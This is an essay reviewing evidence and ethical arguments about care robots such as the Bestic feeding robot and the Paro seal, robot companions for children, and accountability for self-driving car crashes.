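The later study was about the Bestic, a Swedish feeding robot. The idea came from an economist with post-polio syndrome who wanted a way to feed himself, so a user was involved from the beginning. Even so, many potential users couldn't manage the five-button panel on the first version, and the designers replaced it with a single button. They also chose quiet motors so that the robot would blend into a shared meal.

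One user, 27-year-old Tonni, preferred to eat dinner alone in his room with a film on. The robot let him control the spoon, but to attach its table to his wheelchair, staff had to remove the joystick he used to open his door and control his films. He was also afraid of choking when he couldn't call anyone. The staff disliked the arrangement because they couldn't supervise him and believed people in a home should eat together. They also suspected that the robot was there to cut costs.

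The same robot was welcome at his daytime activity centre. Staff there could eat lunch and hold a meeting while Tonni ate, and one of them remarked that feeding another person by hand can be exhausting. This fits an observation in Nickelsen's chapter that feeding robots also provide care for the carers. Tonni himself preferred June, a staff member, to the robot, and the robot to a man named Helge.

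Mossfeldt Nickelsen and Abildgaard conclude that the robot gives people a different mixture of choices and dependencies more than it makes them self-reliant. Their evidence is detailed but limited to 12 interviews and nine hours of observation. All the meals they watched were Tonni's. Their other user, Tanja, gave up the robot after five months, when it fell on the floor and never came back from repair. By then she probably had neck pain from the way she had to sit.

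Tonni's case makes active citizenship look less straightforward than the policy implies. He made a clear choice about how to eat, and his care home didn't like it. The chief executive of the company behind Bestic said that users sometimes need to be more assertive in asking for the device, so the ideal user can argue with staff as well as operate it.

### Real robots in 2026

In 2017, Hasse contrasted the penguin-shaped Silbot with the android in *Ex Machina*. She also objected to describing social robots as having a command of language. Much of this is now out of date. By late 2026, humanoid robots can do some factory work, and language models can hold a fluent conversation in Danish. A Silbot built on such a model could respond to what players said, and nobody would have to translate its lines word for word from Korean.

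But Hasse also argued that robots need massive human support, and better conversation removes only part of that need. Someone would still have to decide whether Silbot should hurry an 80-year-old, and make people feel welcome enough to come back. Feeding is harder still. Bestic's designers were planning to add voice recognition, which would help people who can speak clearly but can't press a button. Annika could say only "yes" and "no", and an assistant reported that she could say yes when she meant no. A machine that could detect her mouth opening might have served her better, but it would then be deciding when she was ready for the next spoonful.

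Most evidence from care settings predates the new humanoids. Blond's interviews in Aarhus ended in 2017, and those about Bestic date from 2018. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* (Nettleton, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent trial, on a working neurological ward in Finland. People there greeted the robot, Välkky, with excitement, and their expectations changed during the trial. A robot like Välkky might save a nurse some work, but it needs an operator to control it from a distance, as Silbot did when it was used to teach English.

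None of these studies covers robots in routine care in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much help the newest ones need from staff. Success in factories is weak evidence, because robots handling machine parts don't have to cope with a person who turns their head during a meal to see who has come in.

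## Two ethical cases: robot companions and self-driving cars

A feeding robot succeeds if the person eats. It is less clear what a robot companion should achieve, and some people think robots should not be companions at all. In "Robot companions for children and older people: ethical issues and evidence", Amanda Sharkey, Natalie Wood and Raihah Aminuddin argue that for children, the risks outweigh any expected benefits in most cases. Older people also face risks, such as less human contact and less privacy. But the researchers see a better case for robot pets for people with cognitive impairments, because the pets might give them opportunities they would otherwise lack.

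### Companions for children

Amanda Sharkey had already written about robot childcare with Noel Sharkey in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, where they explain why they regard a robot differently from a teddy bear. A child who asks what the bear thinks also supplies its answer, and knows that this is a game. A robot moves and speaks even when nobody is next to it, so the child may come to believe that the relationship is real.

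They cite an experiment in which Kahn and colleagues gave preschoolers Sony's robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog. The children described the two similarly, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. In another study, toddlers in a day-care centre hugged and touched a small humanoid robot more than they did a teddy bear.

These studies are evidence that children bond with robots, but not that the bond harms them. Sharkey and Sharkey base their case for harm on research about neglect and attachment, which suggests that young children suffer without a responsive carer. They also quote online reviews of a Hello Kitty robot, which they admit they can't authenticate. In one, a parent is delighted that a little boy no longer asks to go to the park. Their argument is strongest where a robot replaces a parent for much of the day. They have no ethical objection to robots as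 toys or in science teaching.

Writing around 2010, Sharkey and Sharkey tried to foresee the next 5 to 15 years. Toys that run on language models can now hold the kind of conversation they expected, but robots that bathe and dress toddlers have not reached ordinary homes. Today it is more likely that a child will confide in a toy for hours while adults do the rest of the care. Sharkey and Sharkey had already asked who would have access to recordings of these conversations.

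Recent trials hardly cover this situation. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials of social robots with 2,476 participants. Thirteen trials involved autistic or hospitalised children, and only two of the 34 took place in the community or at home. Five trials measured the social and communication skills of 151 autistic children in total. The average effect favoured robots, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out harm. In one of the five, children's eye contact improved about as much with a human therapist as with a robot.

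The results on stress are also mixed. In one trial, the stress hormone cortisol fell much further in children who had the humanoid robot NAO with them. In another, healthy children's mood worsened more after a stressful task if they had a robot with them.

A robot that distracts a child from a needle may well be one of the exceptions that Sharkey, Wood and Aminuddin allow for when they write "in most cases". Their general conclusion is still precautionary, because nobody has followed children through years of robot companionship. That caution is reasonable for children who have people to play with, since they have little to gain from a robot.

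### A seal for people with dementia

Paro, the chapter's main example, is a robot shaped like a baby seal, 57 centimetres long and weighing about two and a half kilos. People can hold it even if they can no longer follow a conversation. It can't crawl, but it responds to stroking and speech by moving its flippers, blinking and making noises.

The claim about missing opportunities is plausible. According to *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (2026), most Australian care homes don't let residents keep pets, and visits from animals raise concerns about infection and animal welfare. But what a resident would "otherwise lack" depends partly on the home. If managers cut staff until nobody has time to sit with residents, a robot seal will look like a great improvement. This worry is realistic, because the staff who worked with feeding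 robots in Denmark did not get to keep the time they saved. The argument for Paro is sound only if residents have the seal in addition to human company.

Having less company could also harm residents' health. *Granny and the robots*, another paper on the ethics of robot care, cites a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Early dementia can itself make people withdraw, so the study doesn't prove that loneliness was the cause.

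The most informative trial, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), compared Paro, a plush toy that looked the same, and usual care among 415 people in 28 Australian care homes. Nobody led the sessions, so a helper's influence can't explain the results. On video, residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care, though a standard agitation questionnaire found no difference. Paro's only advantage over the plush toy was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. A home that mainly wants calmer residents might therefore do nearly as well with the much cheaper toy.

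Pooling the trials doesn't make the case much stronger. Kim and Jeon express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Across the four trials that measured agitation, all using Paro and involving 484 people in total, the average benefit was 0.32. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from -0.07 to 0.71, which leaves open the possibility of no benefit. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises an earlier review that found a similar effect on agitation, 0.38, and counted it as statistically significant. That review found no change in depression or quality of life.

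Kim and Jeon found only one statistically significant benefit, for the broader group of symptoms that includes anxiety, delusions and apathy. The effect size was 0.44, so the average person with a robot did better than roughly two-thirds of those without one. This result comes from six trials with 650 people, and leaving out any one of five of those trials makes it non-significant. The largest effect came from a simpler robot pet, not from Paro. The published report of one Paro trial is so inconsistent that it is unclear whether anxiety rose or fell. For a new care home, Kim and Jeon put the plausible range of effects at -0.42 to 1.30, so the home can't count on any benefit.

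A newer trial raises the question of who benefits. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) placed Paro in the common rooms of six Japanese group homes for one-hour sessions, either once or three times a week, over a month. The difference in symptoms among the 85 residents analysed was not significant, but caregivers' reported burden fell by 3.3 points more on a 60-point scale in the homes with three weekly sessions.

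The trial had no group without Paro, and the homes that used it more had reported less burden from the start. The staff who supplied the scores also knew how often Paro was used. One of the researchers, Takanori Shibata, developed Paro, although he took no part in collecting or analysing the data. Even if the result is accepted, it is mainly a benefit to staff. *Granny and the robots* had warned that designers of care robots often focus more on the lives of carers than on those of the people they care for. Less exhausted carers may be kinder to residents, but the trial did not measure that.

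### What evidence can decide

Sharkey, Wood and Aminuddin argue that anyone judging a robot companion should look for evidence of its effects and of what robots can do now or soon. Otherwise, a robot might be condemned for harms it doesn't cause or approved for abilities it doesn't have. But they also argue that evidence can't determine the final judgment. Suppose Paro calmed a woman with dementia because she thought it was a live animal. A trial could measure how much calmer she was, but it couldn't show whether that justified the deception or how many fewer visits from her son it would make up for.

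It is also hard to decide which evidence should count. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) surveyed 67 visitors to an exhibition after they had handled robot pets. In response to an open question, 60 percent raised no ethical concerns. When they rated possible problems from 1 to 7, unequal access scored highest at 4.7, well above deception at 3.4. This suggests that philosophers have paid too little attention to price. It doesn't show that deception is harmless, since the respondents were 28 years old on average and none of them was being asked to form an attachment to a robot.

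In *Are friends electric?*, Prescott and Robillard (2020) are more hopeful about relationships with robots. Some philosophers argue that a robot can never be a true friend because true friendship requires equality and shared values. Prescott and Robillard reply that many valuable relationships are unequal, including those with animals and between carers and vulnerable people, and that people even treasure objects such as wedding rings. They think what a relationship does for the people in it matters more than what kind of thing a robot is.

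They are right that a relationship needn't be equal to be worth having. But a dog is pleased to see its owner, and nobody thinks a wedding ring feels anything. Paro acts pleased without being pleased, so neither comparison removes the worry about deception. The worry matters less for someone who knows Paro is a machine and enjoys it anyway.

Prescott and Robillard's approach also supports robot companions for children less than it may seem to. They see greater ethical risk in emotional, intense relationships, and a small child's bond with a talking robot could easily be both. They add that an animal-like robot may raise fewer false expectations than a humanoid, because people don't expect a seal to understand them. Their view on this point is close to that of Sharkey's group.

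### Moral life before the self-driving car

A resident can push Paro away, but a pedestrian has no such choice about a self-driving car. Rodogno and Nørskov (2019), in *The automation of ethics*, ask what these cars would do to moral practices, by which they mean such things as taking responsibility after an accident. They begin with three features of moral life that have nothing to do with cars:

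- People have limited powers of thought and motivation.
- Moral norms regulate only part of what people do to one another.
- Some choices are tragic, and moral dilemmas are an inescapable part of life.

They see many central moral practices as responses to these features or expressions of them.

In a hypothetical case, a woman is driving at 50 kilometres an hour when two people step into the road 25 metres ahead, against a red light. She swerves and kills a cyclist in the next lane. Most people would largely excuse her because she had about a second to act. No traffic rule specified whom she should endanger. She may still feel that she has to face the cyclist's family, and they may need to hear from her. Such excuses and apologies make sense among people who can't always choose well and sometimes have no good choice.

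### Dilemmas answered in advance

Rodogno and Nørskov argue that self-driving cars would disrupt this in two ways. One is that programmers would have months, rather than a driver's one second, to decide what a car should do, and they would have to decide beforehand, as if real dilemmas had uncontroversial answers.

A computer's faster reactions sometimes remove the dilemma. A computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road could stop in about 17 metres, so it would hit nobody in the example. If the two people stepped out only 12 metres ahead, it would still hit them, but at about 29 kilometres an hour instead of 50. If it swerved, it would hit the cyclist at close to full speed. This fits Rebecca Davnall's argument that the best option for a car in working order is simply to brake. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023)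 discusses this argument among the objections to comparing crashes with trolley dilemmas.

In the best-known trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Nyholm describes several differences from real crashes. The bystander knows who will die, whereas engineers have to work with probabilities. Philosophy teachers tell students to ignore legal responsibility, but nobody can ignore it after a real crash. The people on the tracks are equally innocent, while the two pedestrians crossed on red. Some philosophers think people who create a danger should bear more of the risk.

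On the other side, Geoff Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which helps physicists although no real gas obeys it exactly. Nyholm concludes that comparing self-driving car crashes to trolley cases is one useful method among several, and that even the comparison's failures show what matters in real crashes. This standard is easy to meet, because almost any comparison is useful if noticing its faults counts.

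Rodogno and Nørskov can accept most of these objections. Their argument requires only that driving involve conflicts without an agreed answer, even if crashes don't look like trolley cases. Everyday driving has plenty of these conflicts. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic, so its software has to determine how much risk each person bears.

The public disagrees about such conflicts. In the Moral Machine experiment, a huge online survey, answers differed between countries, for example on whether to spare the young before the old. The same research group found that people want their own car to protect its passengers and other people's cars to minimise total harm. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, asks whether intuitions about trolley cases respond to morally relevant differences. If they don't, surveys of those intuitions are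 a poor guide for programmers.

The weak step in the argument is "as if there existed uncontroversial answers". A government can set a speed limit, knowing that a lower one would save lives, without pretending that everyone agrees. It could set rules for self-driving cars in the same way. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving already requires these cars to put human life first and forbids them to weigh people by personal characteristics. Programming can also make a dilemma more controversial. In 2016 a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would put their occupants first, but he retracted this after an outcry.

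Newer driving systems complicate the argument further. Some companies train neural networks on recordings of human drivers and on simulated practice, so no engineer has to write a rule for a case involving two pedestrians and a cyclist. The developers still choose the recordings, the penalties for different simulated collisions, and the tests a car must pass. A heavy penalty for leaving the lane, for instance, will favour braking over swerving. But fatal dilemmas are rare in the recordings, and the car's response to one may be a side effect that nobody considered. In that case, nobody has treated the dilemma as solved, and it is harder to say who made the choice.

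### Who answers for the harm

The other disruption Rodogno and Nørskov expect is that accountability will dissipate, making it harder after an accident to find anyone who will take responsibility and help to repair human relations. Suppose a self-driving car swerves and kills a cyclist. The passenger was reading, the engineers had never heard of the street, and the company can truthfully say that its cars are safer than human drivers.

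Real crashes give this prediction some support. Nyholm recounts that Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016. Tesla expressed sympathy but denied responsibility after a driver using its Autopilot died the same year. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona, and Uber offered her family a settlement. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the backup driver, who had less influence than Uber over how the car was built, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

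New laws assign legal responsibility more clearly. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless, and courts can presume a defect if the technology makes proof too difficult. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to implement fully in 2027, makes an authorised company responsible for how a car drives itself. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from most driving offences.

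These laws make it easier for the cyclist's family to find a company to sue, though they might still lose, because a car that braked as well as any car could is hardly defective. Coeckelbergh, in *Responsibility and the Moral Phenomenology of Using Self-Driving Cars*, distinguishes responsibility *for* what one does from responsibility *to* other people. The new rules mostly deal with the first kind, so even if a company has to pay, the family may not have anyone to face who was there and is sorry.

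How much this loss matters is debatable. Unlike a remorseful driver, a company can change the behaviour of every car it has on the road, as Google promised to do after the collision with the bus. It is also some relief that no driver has to live with having killed someone. Human drivers don't always take responsibility either, since some flee and others say nothing on a lawyer's advice. If self-driving cars killed far fewer people, many families would presumably accept a worse apology in exchange for a lower risk of losing someone in a crash.
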